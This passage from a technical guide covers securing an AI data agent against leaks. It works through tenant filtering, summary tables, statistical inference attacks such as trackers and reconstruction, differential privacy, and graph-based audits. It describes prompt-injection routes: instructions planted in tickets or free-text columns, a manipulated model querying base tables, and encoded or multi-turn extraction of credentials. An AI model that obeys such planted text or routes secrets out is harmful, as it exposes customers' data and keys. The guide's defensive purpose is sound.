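4. A model receives the names and columns of those subqueries, without the names of the underlying tables, and writes SQL to answer the question.
5. The system joins the two pieces of SQL and runs them on Databricks under a shared service account.

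For the retailer, the combined query might look like this:

```sql
WITH my_sales AS (                     -- written by ordinary code
  SELECT day, revenue FROM daily_sales
  WHERE region = 'north')
SELECT SUM(revenue) FROM my_sales;     -- written by the model
```

This is much better than a filter in the prompt, because the `my_sales` subquery contains only rows for the north, even if the model's query doesn't mention regions or a user asks for another region by name.

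PAR Technology goes further and claims that even a fully manipulated model cannot reach other data, because it isn't shown the underlying tables. The post calls the subqueries a sandbox, but in SQL they are only named parts of a larger query. The model could bypass them by writing `SELECT SUM(revenue) FROM daily_sales` as the second part. The table name is not hard to guess, and a user could supply it in the question.

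Whether that query succeeds depends on the service account's permissions. The post mentions restricted access controls for the account, but doesn't describe per-user permissions or a check on the table names in the model's SQL. Since the account must read the shared tables to build everyone's subqueries, a correct guess could return another business's data unless PAR has a safeguard that the post leaves out. PAR could prevent this by rejecting any model-written query that names anything other than the prepared subqueries. A stronger fix would be for the database to filter the tables by user, as Lake Formation does for the insurance agent.

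The post also describes all three layers of the design as deterministic, although a language model performs the check in step 2. That check probably makes answers more accurate, but it can't guarantee that a harmful question is rejected.

PAR reports over 50,000 production queries in which no tenant saw another's data. If those queries were independent and no leak went unnoticed, the 95% upper bound on the leak rate would be about 3 in 50,000, or 0.006%. This is encouraging for ordinary use but is little evidence about deliberate attacks, since the post doesn't include the number of queries that were attempts to get around the filter.

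### Enforcing the filter in the database or the application

Baig and colleagues compare two places to put a tenant filter. Putting it in each tool is risky because a developer may forget it. With 30 tools and 20 tables, there are up to 600 places to forget it, and each omission would return another tenant's rows without an error.

In the engine-enforced design, the application's account can read a set of views but not the base tables that hold the original records. Each view joins its table to a function that returns the tenants in the session's scope. If a developer or an agent bypasses the application and queries a base table, MySQL returns error 1142, its equivalent of PostgreSQL's permission error.

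In the application-enforced design, all queries must pass through one module. Its database function accepts only a query object, not plain SQL text, and the module creates that object with the tenant filter already attached. A developer who tries to skip the filter gets a program error. But the module's database account can read every row in every table, so any code that opens its own connection with it can read every tenant's data.

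The hotel company's production system uses the weaker, application-enforced design. The stronger, engine-enforced design would require changes to the main production database, which need formal approval. The researchers saw error 1142 only on a local copy of the database structure, so they have not shown that the engine-enforced design works in production.

Some evidence suggests that the weaker design works as intended. An automated analysis of the source code found no tool that bypassed the module. In a test that applied a real user's permissions to every table the tools can use, no query returned a row from outside that user's hotels. These results cover only one version of the code and one user. A tool added later could bypass the module by opening its own connection, and the database would allow it.

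### Joins that cross tenants

Filtering the main table of a query doesn't filter the tables joined to it. Suppose a tool lists a hotel's reservations and joins each one to a table of guests:

```sql
SELECT r.arrival, g.name, g.phone
FROM reservations r LEFT JOIN guests g ON g.id = r.guest_id
WHERE r.hotel_id = 12;
```

The condition restricts the reservations to hotel 12 but doesn't restrict the guests. This would be harmless if every reservation pointed to a guest record from the same hotel. In the system that Baig and colleagues studied, hotels share a guest registry, so a returning guest's booking at one hotel can point to a record that another hotel created.

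The researchers checked the relationships between tables across the whole database. About two fifths of these relationships crossed from one tenant to another at least once. In the worst one, 15.72% of rows crossed, and every crossing record the researchers inspected included a name and a telephone number. Another relationship from the same table crossed in only 0.0014% of rows, so a developer could not have guessed the risk from the table's name. The researchers calculated these shares without running the unsafe join or extracting guest records.

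Their module now adds a tenant condition to every joined table. This presumably means a hotel can lose access to a returning guest's details if another hotel created the record. The company could instead decide that a booking entitles a hotel to see the guest's name, and write that rule explicitly. Row-level security also covers joined tables automatically, but only those that have their own policy.

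### The cost of a badly written filter

A secure filter can be slow enough that developers are tempted to remove it. Databases find rows quickly with an index, which works like the index of a book. To use one on `hotel_id`, the database generally needs to compare the column directly with a value. That is easy when a user has one hotel. When the scope is a list stored in the session, the obvious solution is a function that checks whether each hotel is in the list:

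```sql
WHERE JSON_CONTAINS(@scope, CAST(hotel_id AS JSON))
```

The column is now inside a function, so MySQL cannot jump to the relevant entries and has to check all of them. The alternative turns the list into a small temporary table and joins to it:

```sql
JOIN JSON_TABLE(@scope, '$[*]' COLUMNS (h INT PATH '$')) s
  ON hotel_id = s.h
```

The function and the join return the same rows, but with three hotels in scope, the function took a median of 5,781 milliseconds, 57 times as long as the join's 101. Listing the hotels directly in the query took 81 milliseconds, but the application has to write that filter into every query. The join is faster only if the table has an index on the tenant column, and about a fifth of the tables that the tools could use had no such index.

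Baig and colleagues also compared the production system's filter with the query form that the engine-enforced views would use. The table shows median times in milliseconds.

| Hotels in scope | Application-enforced filter | Engine-enforced form |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,378 | 186 |
| 3 | 444 | 383 |
| 10 | 1,065 | 892 |
| 20 | 10,117 | 1,549 |

At 20 hotels, the engine-enforced form was about 6.5 times faster than the application's filter. The gap is small at 3 and 10 hotels because MySQL uses the tenant index for both forms. Somewhere between 10 and 15 hotels, it stops using that index for the application's filter and searches by the column that marks deleted records instead.

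The researchers attribute most of the slowdown to the lack of an index covering both columns. They could not add one to the read-only copy they were measuring, so they have not tested this explanation. If they are right, a new index might remove much of the stronger design's speed advantage. The measurements also come from one database under live traffic, and the exact ratios will differ elsewhere. In this system, at least, the company could have the database enforce the filter without slowing queries.

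## What do summary tables hide, and what can still leak through them?

Grants and row policies leave the payment key in the same database as the figures the agent reads, so one careless permission could expose it. The retailer can instead calculate the figures in advance and give the agent only the results, in a summary table in a different database.

### Building `daily_sales`

The amounts in the table come from `orders` and the regions from `customers`. The retailer first creates an empty table in a schema of its own:

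```sql
CREATE SCHEMA summary;
CREATE TABLE summary.daily_sales (
  day     date,
  region  text CHECK (region IN ('north', 'south', 'east', 'west')),
  orders  integer,
  revenue numeric,
  PRIMARY KEY (day, region)
);
```

A scheduled job then updates the table every night:

1. The job logs in with its own credential, which the agent's server does not have. The job's role can read a few columns of `orders` and `customers` and can change `summary.daily_sales`. It has no permission on `integration_tokens` or `support_tickets`.
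2. The job deletes the last 30 days of totals, because cancellations change old figures.
3. It groups the orders from those days by day and region, then counts them and adds up their amounts.
4. It writes the four listed columns to the summary table and disconnects.

Steps 2 to 4 take two statements, which the job runs as one transaction so that nobody sees a half-empty table:

```sql
DELETE FROM summary.daily_sales WHERE day >= CURRENT_DATE - 30;

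INSERT INTO summary.daily_sales (day, region, orders, revenue)
SELECT o.order_date, c.region, COUNT(*), SUM(o.amount)
FROM orders o JOIN customers c ON c.customer_id = o.customer_id
WHERE o.order_date >= CURRENT_DATE - 30
  AND o.order_date < CURRENT_DATE
GROUP BY o.order_date, c.region;
```

The agent's server uses a different login that can read only the `summary` schema. The query lists its columns, so a new column of delivery notes in `orders` would not appear in the summary.

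The agent must not be able to change the job's query, or the leak in the earlier `save_report` example could happen again. The developers therefore write the query, and the agent has no tool that edits or starts the job.

This design passes the earlier test for non-disclosure. The job never reads the table that contains the payment key, so every total would stay the same if the retailer replaced the key. A password in a support ticket is safe for the same reason.

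The retailer can summarise tickets too, for example in a table `weekly_tickets(week, category, tickets)` with a fixed list of categories. A manager could then learn that delivery complaints had doubled without the agent reading any of them. If a language model assigns the categories, that model still receives any passwords in the tickets. An instruction hidden in a ticket might also make the model choose the wrong category, but the instruction could not add text to the table as long as ordinary code rejects any category not on the list.

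### Why a separate copy is stronger than a view

A query on the summary table reads only stored totals. A view could show the agent the same four columns, but the database would read `orders` and `customers` each time the agent queried the view, so the protection would depend on the view's owner and options being set correctly.

If the summary table is in the production database, the agent's login connects to the same database that contains `integration_tokens`, so a mistake in the login's permissions or a flaw in the database could still expose the key. Moving the summary table to a separate server removes this risk, because the agent's login then does not exist on the production server and a firewall can block connections to that server. Even an attacker with full control of the summary server would find only totals.

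For this to hold, the job should connect to both servers and write the results to the summary server. If the summary server fetched the data itself, it would need a production credential, which an attacker who broke into that server could steal.

A materialised view stores the results of a query, which the database recalculates on command. In *How to safely let AI Agents query your data*, Mehta recommends making materialised views the only data that agents can reach, partly because they separate agents from live sources. This is sensible, but a carefully chosen view is not always a summary. One of Mehta's examples leaves out social security and card numbers but keeps each customer's name and email address. Another groups events by customer and day, so every row describes one customer.

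A third example is meant to show account managers only their own customers, by comparing the account's owner with `CURRENT_USER()`. PostgreSQL applies such a filter to a materialised view when it refreshes the view, and it runs the refresh as the view's owner, so everyone who could read the view would see the same accounts. An ordinary view or a row policy can apply the filter separately for each user.

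### Text that survives the summary

A summary can still carry an attack if one of its columns copies text from customers. Suppose the retailer's checkout page has a text box where customers enter how they heard about the shop, and the job adds their answers as a `source` column. `GROUP BY source` creates a separate group for each distinct answer. If someone types an instruction to the agent, that instruction appears in its own row of the summary table, and the agent may read it the next time a manager asks about marketing.

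A "top comments" column is riskier because it copies whole sentences, which might include a password. Requiring each comment to come from at least five customers would exclude most passwords, but an attacker could still get an instruction to the agent into the column by submitting it from five accounts.

Aggregate functions can still expose individual values. `MAX(message)` returns the full text of the message that comes last alphabetically, and `STRING_AGG` can join every message together. Numeric columns can hold secrets too, so `MAX(pin)` returns somebody's PIN.

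The job should instead match each answer to a fixed list, such as `search`, `friend` and `advert`, and record anything else as `other`. The `CHECK` rule on `region` gives some protection against mistakes because an unexpected value makes the job fail. Product names are usually safe if the retailer's staff write them. If outside sellers can name their own products, the summary can use product numbers, and the application can add the names after the agent has finished.

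Governed Agent's *Name the Monster*, a newsletter article that applies Willison's "lethal trifecta" to data agents, counts both ticket text and values that customers control as untrusted input. It argues that designers usually can't remove untrusted input, because the agent needs to read the ticket or document to do its job. That is true of a support agent, but not of an analytics agent that reads only figures and fixed categories, because it never reads anything a customer wrote.

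### Small groups

Once the summary contains no free text, the remaining leaks are of customers' private information. *Data Security*, by Denning and Denning, distinguishes access controls, which determine what data a user may read, from inference controls, which prevent people from deducing confidential facts by combining statistics. The payment key needs only access control, because it was never part of any total and so can't be deduced from them. Customers' spending is included in the totals, so a reader can sometimes work out how much a particular customer spent.

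The easiest case is a group of one. Denning and Schlorer, in *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases*, use the example of a group with only one female professor. At the retailer, if just one customer in the east orders on a quiet Tuesday, the revenue for that row is what that customer spent. The usual precaution is small-group suppression, which leaves out any group below a minimum size. The job can do this with one more line:

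```sql
HAVING COUNT(DISTINCT o.customer_id) >= 5
```

The rule counts customers because five orders might all come from one person. Snowflake's *Implementing entity-level privacy with aggregation policies* describes a similar choice in its data warehouse, where a minimum can apply to rows or to distinct entities. In its example, a company counts households instead of individual viewers because it wants to protect whole households.

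If the job leaves out a row, the agent may take the missing figure for zero. The job could merge small groups instead. According to Snowflake's *Aggregation policies*, the warehouse combines groups below the minimum size into a remainder group. Its example uses the heights of six mountains and a minimum size of three. Three of the mountains are in New Hampshire, so the query returns their average height. Two are in Vermont and one is in Massachusetts, so the query returns a single average for both states, 3,543.

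Someone who looks up the two Vermont mountains, at 4,395 and 4,229, can still calculate the third:

$$3 \times 3{,}543 - 4{,}395 - 4{,}229 = 2{,}005.$$

The true height is 2,006, and the difference is due to rounding. Mountain heights are public, but two people in a group of three could use the same calculation to work out the third person's salary if they shared their own.

Grand totals can also undo suppression. If the retailer hides Tuesday's revenue in the east but publishes the national total, anyone can find the hidden figure by subtracting the other three regions from the total. The job would have to hide a second region or leave out the total. A minimum group size gives little protection when one customer dominates the group. If a wholesaler accounts for 95% of the revenue, the group's total is close to the wholesaler's own figure.

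### Subtracting one total from another

Two groups can each be large enough and still reveal one person's spending. Suppose the retailer publishes furniture sales for September in two tables, one by sales region and one by delivery area, with a minimum of five customers per group. In the northern sales region, 12 customers spent 1,840 euros. The northern delivery area contains the same customers except one, who lives across a river, and those 11 spent 1,590 euros. The missing customer therefore spent

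$$1{,}840 - 1{,}590 = 250 \text{ euros}.$$

Anyone who knows who lives across the river now knows how much that person spent. Raising the minimum to ten would make no difference.

Comparing two versions of the same table can also reveal a single order. The nightly job recalculates the last 30 days, so a cancellation changes an old total. If the north's figures for 3 October fall by one order and 250 euros overnight, someone who asked before and after the change can infer that a customer cancelled a 250-euro order.

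Denning, Denning and Schwartz (1979), in *The Tracker*, showed that subtraction works very widely when people can choose their own groups. They studied databases that give exact totals but refuse to answer for groups with fewer than $k$ of the $n$ records. Such databases must also refuse groups with more than $n-k$ records, because subtracting such a group's total from the grand total would reveal the total for the few people left out.

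A tracker is an additional group that makes a forbidden question large enough to answer. Let $q(C)$ be the total for a forbidden small group $C$. Let $T$ be any group with between $2k$ and $n-2k$ records, and let $\bar{T}$ be everyone outside it. Then

$$q(C) = q(C \cup T) + q(C \cup \bar{T}) - \bigl(q(T) + q(\bar{T})\bigr).$$

Every total on the right comes from a group that the database permits. The first two totals together count everyone once and the members of $C$ a second time, so subtracting the total for everyone leaves the total for $C$.

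The paper's example has 12 university employees and a minimum group size of two. Dodd is the only female professor of computer science, so the database refuses to disclose her salary. The questioner uses the seven men as the tracker:

- Dodd and the men earn $119,000 in total.
- Dodd and the women earn $90,000. Dodd is already one of the five women, so this is simply the women's total.
- All 12 employees earn $194,000, which the questioner gets by adding the men's total to the women's.

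Dodd therefore earns $119{,}000 + 90{,}000 - 194{,}000 = 15{,}000$ dollars. The same tracker would work for anyone else in the database.

Trackers are also easy to find. Denning and colleagues proved that one exists whenever a database has at least $4k$ records and the questioner can sort them into at least $2k+1$ distinct classes. If the minimum group size $k$ is five, that means 20 records and 11 classes, which nearly any customer table would have. They concluded that a database cannot keep individual records completely secret while giving exact statistics for arbitrary groups.

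The result still matters for current products. Snowflake's aggregation policies generally let a query filter rows in any way, as long as the resulting groups are large enough. Snowflake warns that a malicious user might work out a value from an individual row with enough queries, and recommends the feature for partners the data owner already trusts. Giving the agent `run_sql` on `orders` behind such a policy is therefore less safe than giving it a summary table.

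Denning and colleagues suggested a defence that suits summary tables well. The owner divides the records into fixed blocks that do not overlap, and answers questions only about whole blocks. Someone who chooses their questions cleverly can then isolate a block, but never a single record within it. `daily_sales` has this structure because each order belongs to one day and one region. If each block has at least five customers, nobody can isolate one customer's spending by subtracting the table's totals from one another.

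The protection weakens when the retailer adds a second table with different boundaries, as the furniture example shows. A good rule is to build larger groups from whole smaller ones, such as weeks from days and countries from regions, so that the difference between two totals is always a sum of complete blocks. The proof also assumes that the records don't change during the attack, so it doesn't cover the cancelled order. The retailer could reduce that leak by freezing each day's figures after a month and publishing later corrections in batches.

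### Reconstruction from many answers

Rounding the totals would spoil a simple subtraction, but small errors offer less protection when someone can ask many questions. Dinur and Nissim proved this in 2003, and *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) explains their work. Suppose each of $n$ customers has a yes-or-no secret, such as whether they have ever missed a payment. The attacker knows enough about the customers to tell them apart, and can ask how many people in a group have missed a payment. Each answer may be wrong by up to $\alpha n$.

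In the first attack, the attacker asks about every possible group and then picks any set of guesses that fits all the answers. At most $4\alpha n$ of the guesses will be wrong. Suppose more than $4\alpha n$ were wrong. Then either more than $2\alpha n$ people who had missed a payment would be guessed not to have, or more than $2\alpha n$ who had not would be guessed to have missed one. The attacker has asked about exactly that group, and its guessed and true counts would differ by more than $2\alpha n$. But both counts are within $\alpha n$ of the answer, so they can differ by at most $2\alpha n$, a contradiction.

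With $2^n$ questions about $n$ customers, an attacker can recover at least 80% of the secrets even if the answers are wrong by up to 5% of $n$, but asking that many questions is impossible even for 100 customers. A second attack needs only a number of random questions proportional to $n$, but works only if the errors are well below $\sqrt{n}$. For 10,000 customers, $\sqrt{n}$ is 100, so rounding each count to the nearest ten, which creates errors of at most five, would probably not stop the second attack.

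These attacks also work in practice. Researchers who co-wrote the article recovered data from Diffix, a commercial system designed to protect privacy. The US Census Bureau demonstrated an attack on a larger scale in 2018, then adopted stronger protection for the 2020 census.

This is a reason for the retailer not to let an agent count arbitrary groups in `customers`, even with rounded answers. It matters much less for `daily_sales`, which contains only 1,460 revenue figures a year ($4 \times 365$) for groups the retailer chose. Cohen and colleagues note that histograms, which also put each record into one category, do not support the attack in the same way.

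### Differential privacy and its cost

Differential privacy limits how much any published result can depend on one person. Near and Darais (2023), in a draft of *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, describe it as a promise that the outcome of an analysis will be about the same whether or not you contribute your data. Formally, let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ by one person's data. A randomised procedure $M$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $E$ of possible results,

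$$\Pr[M(D) \in E] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in E].$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, including a customer can make any result at most about 11% more likely. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means more privacy and less accuracy.

The usual method is to add random noise. For a total, the noise must be large enough to hide the most that one person could contribute, so the retailer first needs to cap each customer's contribution. Suppose it sets the cap at 500 euros and adds noise from a Laplace distribution, a common choice. The scale of the noise is the cap divided by $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the noise shifts the total by less than about 1,500 euros 95% of the time.

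This would hide the 250-euro purchase but make the total of 1,840 euros useless. For the north's weekly revenue of 92,400, the error would usually be below 1.6%, and the manager could still see that sales had risen from 84,000. The cap would also lower the reported revenue if some customers spent more than 500 euros, so finance staff would still need the exact figures.

The guarantee weakens with each new figure that includes the same person's data. *Formally Private Definitions, Fundamental Mechanisms, and Algorithms* describes $\varepsilon$ as a privacy loss budget. If the retailer publishes weekly totals with $\varepsilon = 1$ each, a customer who buys every week has a combined $\varepsilon$ of 52 for the year, a guarantee that is practically worthless. The job should also add the noise once and store the result. If the server added fresh noise to each answer, someone could ask repeatedly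 and average out the noise.

Organisations have to choose $\varepsilon$ themselves. According to *Formally Private Case Studies*, the US Census Bureau reported $\varepsilon = 17.14$ for its file on persons, with a small additional allowance of $10^{-10}$. Since $e^{17.14}$ is about 28 million, the formal limit is very loose. Actual attacks may reveal far less than the limit permits, but the label "differentially private" means little without the value of $\varepsilon$. The final guidelines from NIST, the US standards institute, are meant to help buyers assess privacy claims. NIST's announcement gave the example of a vendor who promises that its software makes it impossible to identify anyone.

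Differential privacy is probably excessive for the retailer's internal agent if managers can already look up individual orders. It is more useful for figures that the retailer publishes or shares with other businesses. It also doesn't replace access control. Near and Darais point out that a leak of the raw data cancels the privacy guarantee, so adding noise to the totals would achieve nothing if the agent could also read `orders`.

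### What curated views and semantic layers leave within reach

A semantic layer, like the one behind `get_metric`, exists mainly to keep metrics consistent, not to hide data. Cube's *AI Agents for Data Analysis*, from a company that sells a semantic layer, explains that the layer also applies the access rules before it queries the data warehouse, and that the agent never receives the database credentials.

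That protects the credentials, but the layer's own login may still have broad rights. A layer that serves finance, sales and support has to read data for all three, and the easiest setup is a login that can read every table. A wrongly defined metric or a flaw in the layer could then expose anything in the warehouse. Cube can also store precomputed results for common requests, much like summary tables. These are meant to save time and money, and don't by themselves narrow what the login can read.

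Semantic layers also let users break down a metric by dimensions such as region, product or customer type. This may let someone choose overlapping groups and subtract one group's figure from another's. If a developer defines the text of a support ticket as a dimension, the layer will return that text too.

| Design | What the agent can reach | What else the login behind it can read | Can totals overlap? |
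|---|---|---|---|
| Summary tables on a separate server | Precomputed totals for fixed groups | Nothing | Only if the retailer publishes tables with different boundaries |
| Curated views | The rows and columns in the views, sometimes including names or free text | Nothing directly, but the view owner can read the base tables | Yes, if the agent can choose its own filters |
| Semantic layer | Every defined metric, divided by any permitted dimension | Possibly every table in the warehouse | Yes, unless the layer restricts the combinations |

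In Snowflake, an aggregation policy that sets a minimum group size for a view does not apply to the underlying table, so anyone with permission on that table can still read individual records.

The retailer can combine the designs by giving the semantic layer a login that can read only the `summary` schema, so a mistake in the layer can expose only totals. The layer can then define average order value as revenue divided by orders, so that every manager gets the same figure. Some metrics, such as weekly customer counts, need their own summary table, because adding up the daily counts would double-count anyone who ordered on both Monday and Tuesday.

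## How can a team check that no route remains?

The retailer now has a separate summary database, a restricted login and tools with fixed arguments. Each of these blocks some routes to a credential, but a route can run through several parts that each look harmless. A team can look for such routes by drawing the system as a graph, a set of points joined by arrows, and searching it.

Each point is something that can hold text, such as a question, a tool's reply, a database role, a table, a file, a log or a secret. The team draws an arrow from A to B if text in B can reach A. This happens when A reads B, when A calls B and receives its reply, or when B writes to A. A log therefore has an arrow to every program that writes to it. A route to a credential is a path of arrows from the model's context to a secret.

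The team needs to draw the sales server as separate points, one for the part that logs in to the database and others for the parts that reply to the model. If the whole server is a single point, every working system appears to leak, because the model calls the server and the server reads the database password from its configuration file. The team draws an arrow from one part to another only if the code can copy text that way. Where there is no arrow, someone has to read the code to confirm that it can't copy text between those parts.

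### A worked audit

Suppose the retailer's staff wanted to ask why a report was late, so a developer added a second tool, `search_logs(text, day)`. The team lists these arrows:

| From | To | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Question, sales reply, log reply | The host puts all three in the context |
| Sales reply | `sales_agent` role, error text | `get_sales` returns rows or an error |
| `sales_agent` role | `daily_sales` | The role has permission to read it |
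| `daily_sales` | Order dates and amounts, customer regions | The nightly job calculates totals from these columns |
| Log reply | Server log | `search_logs` reads it |
| Server log | Error text | The server records every error |
| Error text | Connection string | The database library includes it after a failed login |
| Server's login step | Configuration file | The server reads its password there |
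| Configuration file | Connection string | The file contains it |
| Administrator role | `integration_tokens` | The role can read every table |
| `integration_tokens` | Payment key | The key is a row in the table |

The search starts at the context and follows every arrow. It reaches the two replies, and the first route to the connection string runs from the context through the sales reply and the error text. The developers close this route by making `get_sales` return the code `database_unavailable` instead of the library's message, which removes the arrow from the sales reply to the error text.

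The second search still finds a route to the connection string, this time through the log reply, the server log and the error text. A user could follow it without causing an error, by searching the log for the word "password". The developers now strip the connection string from the error before the server does anything else with it. Doing this first would have closed both routes at once.

A third search should still find a route, because last month's log entries contain the connection string, which creates a direct arrow from the server log to the secret. The retailer replaces the database password, so the one in the old entries no longer works. The search then reaches sales figures, questions and cleaned error messages, but no live secret. The payment key was out of reach throughout, since no path leads from the context to the administrator role.

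For a larger system, a short program can do the search:

```python
def reachable(start, arrows):
    found, waiting = {start}, [start]
    while waiting:
        for item in arrows.get(waiting.pop(), ()):
            if item not in found:
                found.add(item)
                waiting.append(item)
    return found

leaks = reachable("context", arrows) & secrets
```

If `leaks` is empty, the graph satisfies the condition for non-disclosure, $\mathrm{Reach}(p) \cap S = \varnothing$. The program follows each arrow at most once, so a graph with twice as many points and arrows takes about twice as long to check. *PACE* (2026) describes a system that checks agents' actions as they run and also uses one pass over a graph to decide which connections to cut.

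### Finding the arrows

The search cannot find a route through an arrow that nobody drew. The team should therefore take as many arrows as possible from the running system rather than from memory. In PostgreSQL, this query lists the tables and views from which `sales_agent` may read at least one column:

```sql
SELECT oid::regclass
FROM pg_class
WHERE relkind IN ('r', 'p', 'v', 'm', 'f')
  AND has_any_column_privilege('sales_agent', oid, 'SELECT');
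```

The result includes permissions that the role inherits from other roles. It omits tables that the role can read only by switching to another role or by calling a function that runs with its owner's rights, so the team has to list those tables separately.

A hand-written list soon goes out of date. Baig and colleagues kept a list of the tables their tools could use, with a few facts about each. When they compared it with the live database, they found three wrong entries. One error had caused a tool to return records that users had deleted. They now repeat the comparison every time they run their tests.

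Programs can also search a server's code for these routes. *Unsafe by Flow* (2026) presents MCP-BiFlow, which first identifies the functions a client can call through a tool. It then traces data from requests to sensitive operations, and from internal sources to tool replies. The second trace would find a connection string in an error message.

A clean result from such a program may only mean that it could not read the code. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) tested its scanner on nine deliberately flawed servers. The scanner caught both servers written in Python but none of the seven written in JavaScript, a language it handled poorly. Running the servers in a sandbox and watching their behavior caught all seven. Because every server was flawed, the test does not show how often either method would raise a false alarm.

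Code scanners can also miss routes that pass through the model. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (2026) explains that established scanners such as CodeQL and Semgrep treat a model's output as opaque, so they lose track of any data that passes through the model. For example, a scanner may miss that text from a web page can become a shell command. The team can avoid this problem by assuming that anything in the context may appear in the arguments of any tool. If a tool saves or sends text, the team draws an arrow from the text's destination to the context.

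### When permissions can change

The search also works only if the arrows stay fixed, but some permissions let their holder change others. If the agent had a tool for adding logins to roles, it could create a new arrow during a session. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman showed in *Protection in operating systems* (1976) that no algorithm can decide, for every possible set of rules, whether someone could eventually acquire a particular permission.

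The take-grant model avoids this result by allowing only four kinds of change. If $x$ has the take right over $y$, it can copy any permission that $y$ holds. If $x$ has the grant right over $y$, it can give $y$ any permission of its own. It can also create a new item and hold any permissions over it, or remove its own permissions. Lipton and Snyder (1977), in *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security*, gave a method for checking whether one item can gain a given permission over another, in time proportional to the size of the graph of items and permissions.

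The check is simplest when every point in the graph is an active program or user. According to Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, $p$ can then acquire a permission if somebody already holds it and a chain of take or grant rights connects $p$ to that holder. The direction of the rights in the chain does not matter.

For example, suppose the nightly job has the take right over the agent, and the job can read `orders`. Permissions seem to flow only towards the job. But the two programs can reverse the flow if they cooperate:

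1. The agent creates a folder and holds take and grant rights over it.
2. The job takes the grant right over the folder from the agent.
3. The job grants the folder its own permission to read `orders`.
4. The agent takes that permission from the folder.

Snyder also defines theft, in which someone acquires a permission that no original owner ever grants to anyone. An owner may still help by accident, for instance by granting a different permission that makes the theft possible. He then calculates the smallest number of users or programs that must act for a permission to spread. A team could use this number to rank routes, because a route that needs only a misled model is more urgent than one that also needs an administrator's help.

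These four rules cover permissions but not information. In *The Sharing of Rights and Information in a Capability-Based Protection System*, Bishop gives the example of a user who is shown a document they have no authority to read. The user gets the information even though their permissions haven't changed. Bishop studies four more rules for such cases. One of them, called post, applies when one party writes to a place that another can read, which is how the connection string travelled through the server log. He proves that a program can decide in linear time whether information can flow from one point to another, even while permissions are changing.

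The model still leaves out a good deal that matters for a data agent:

- **Partial access.** An arrow is either present or absent. It cannot express that `get_sales` returns totals but no individual orders, or that someone could subtract one total from another to find a customer's spending.
- **Programs that refuse.** The basic results assume that every active party cooperates, and Bishop treats any possible flow as one that has occurred. This is a sensible assumption about a misled model but too pessimistic about a carefully written server, so the team has to split the server into parts.
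- **Faults.** If a bug lets the agent bypass a permission, the real system has an arrow that the graph lacks.

The retailer also can't use its graph to rule out misuse, because the graph doesn't record who may see which figures. Surapani and colleagues recommend keeping separate graphs of who gave authority to whom and where information can flow. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) represents permissions simply, with an arrow from user A to A's calendar and none to B's. The retailer can run the search once for each kind of user and compare what the search reaches with what that user may see.

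### Planted secrets

A test can reveal a route that the team missed. The simplest test is to put dummy secrets where real ones might be and then look for them in everything the agent returns. The retailer should do this in a test copy of the system, with a different dummy in each of the four usual places: a database row, a file or environment variable, a tool's configuration and the text of a support ticket. If a dummy appears in a reply, its value identifies which place leaked.

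*Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) planted dummy credentials in environment and configuration files and searched nine output channels for them. Each dummy began with the word `CANARY` and had a random ending. The paper claims that an agent cannot tell the dummies from real credentials by their form, but a capable model could easily recognise the word and treat the value differently. This doesn't matter in a test that calls the tools directly, but a dummy should look like a real key in a test of how a model behaves.

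Finding a dummy credential proves that a route exists, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that no route remains. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) assumes that an attacker may ask for a credential in an encoded form or spread it over several turns, and a search for the exact string would miss both. *PACE* searches for a fixed set of encodings as well as the exact string, but acknowledges that it still misses paraphrases, translations and fragments.

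The team can catch many disguised forms of the key with the earlier test, which replaces the key and changes nothing else. The team makes the same tool calls on two copies of the system that differ only in their dummy values, then compares the replies. The copies need the same data and clock, or harmless differences will hide the important ones. The comparison covers only the calls that the team makes.

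### Tests that must fail and tests that must succeed

A failed query is good evidence that access is blocked only if the control being tested caused the failure. On the summary server, `SELECT * FROM integration_tokens` fails because the table doesn't exist there, so the error doesn't show whether the role's permissions work. A misspelt table name or a lost connection would also produce an error. The team should therefore plant a key in a private table on that server, and pair each test that must fail with a similar one that must succeed.

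| Must fail | Must succeed |
|---|---|
| `sales_agent` reads the private table: permission denied | An administrator reads the same table and finds the dummy key |
| `sales_agent` logs in to the production server: refused | The nightly job logs in to it |
| `get_sales` runs while the database is stopped: only `database_unavailable` | `get_sales` returns known figures once the database restarts |
| `search_logs` looks for the dummy password: no match | `search_logs` looks for `database_unavailable` and finds the recorded error |

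Baig and colleagues tested their server with one user who had no hotels and another who had different hotels. The first received no rows, and the second received only the rows for those hotels. Without the second user, a server that never returned anything would have passed. Kenney and colleagues took the same precaution by requiring one GitHub request to succeed.

A test can also be unable to fail. Baig and colleagues found a hard-coded result in an earlier version of their checks, so it stayed the same whatever the database returned. The team can look for this fault by giving `sales_agent` permission on the private table in the test copy. If the first test in the table of tests still passes, that test is broken.

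The team needs to repeat these checks after every new tool, grant or column. Suppose the retailer adds `run_python` to let the agent draw charts and runs it under the same account as the sales server. The tool can read the configuration file, which creates a new route to the database password even though `get_sales` hasn't changed. A new column in `support_tickets` can also create a route if an existing view includes it.

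Combinations of servers need the same attention. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) counted MCP servers with abilities much like those in Willison's "lethal trifecta". It found 121 that could take in outside content, 149 that could read private data and 89 that could send data over a network. Only two could do all three, so checking servers one at a time would miss most of the dangerous combinations.

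The retailer can run the search and the tests before each release and block any release that fails. It should also run them every night, because an administrator can change a grant without releasing any code.

### What repeated attacks on the model can show

Teams often test an agent by sending it hostile prompts and counting the leaks. Let $p$ be the chance that one such prompt succeeds. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no leaks in $n$ of them is $(1-p)^n$. The largest rate that is still consistent with a clean result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

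$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Zero leaks in 33 trials gives an upper bound of about 9% on the leak rate. (The 10% bound for the written prohibition in the 373-trial experiment comes from a slightly different method.) Zero in 300 gives 1%, and zero in 3,000 gives 0.1%.

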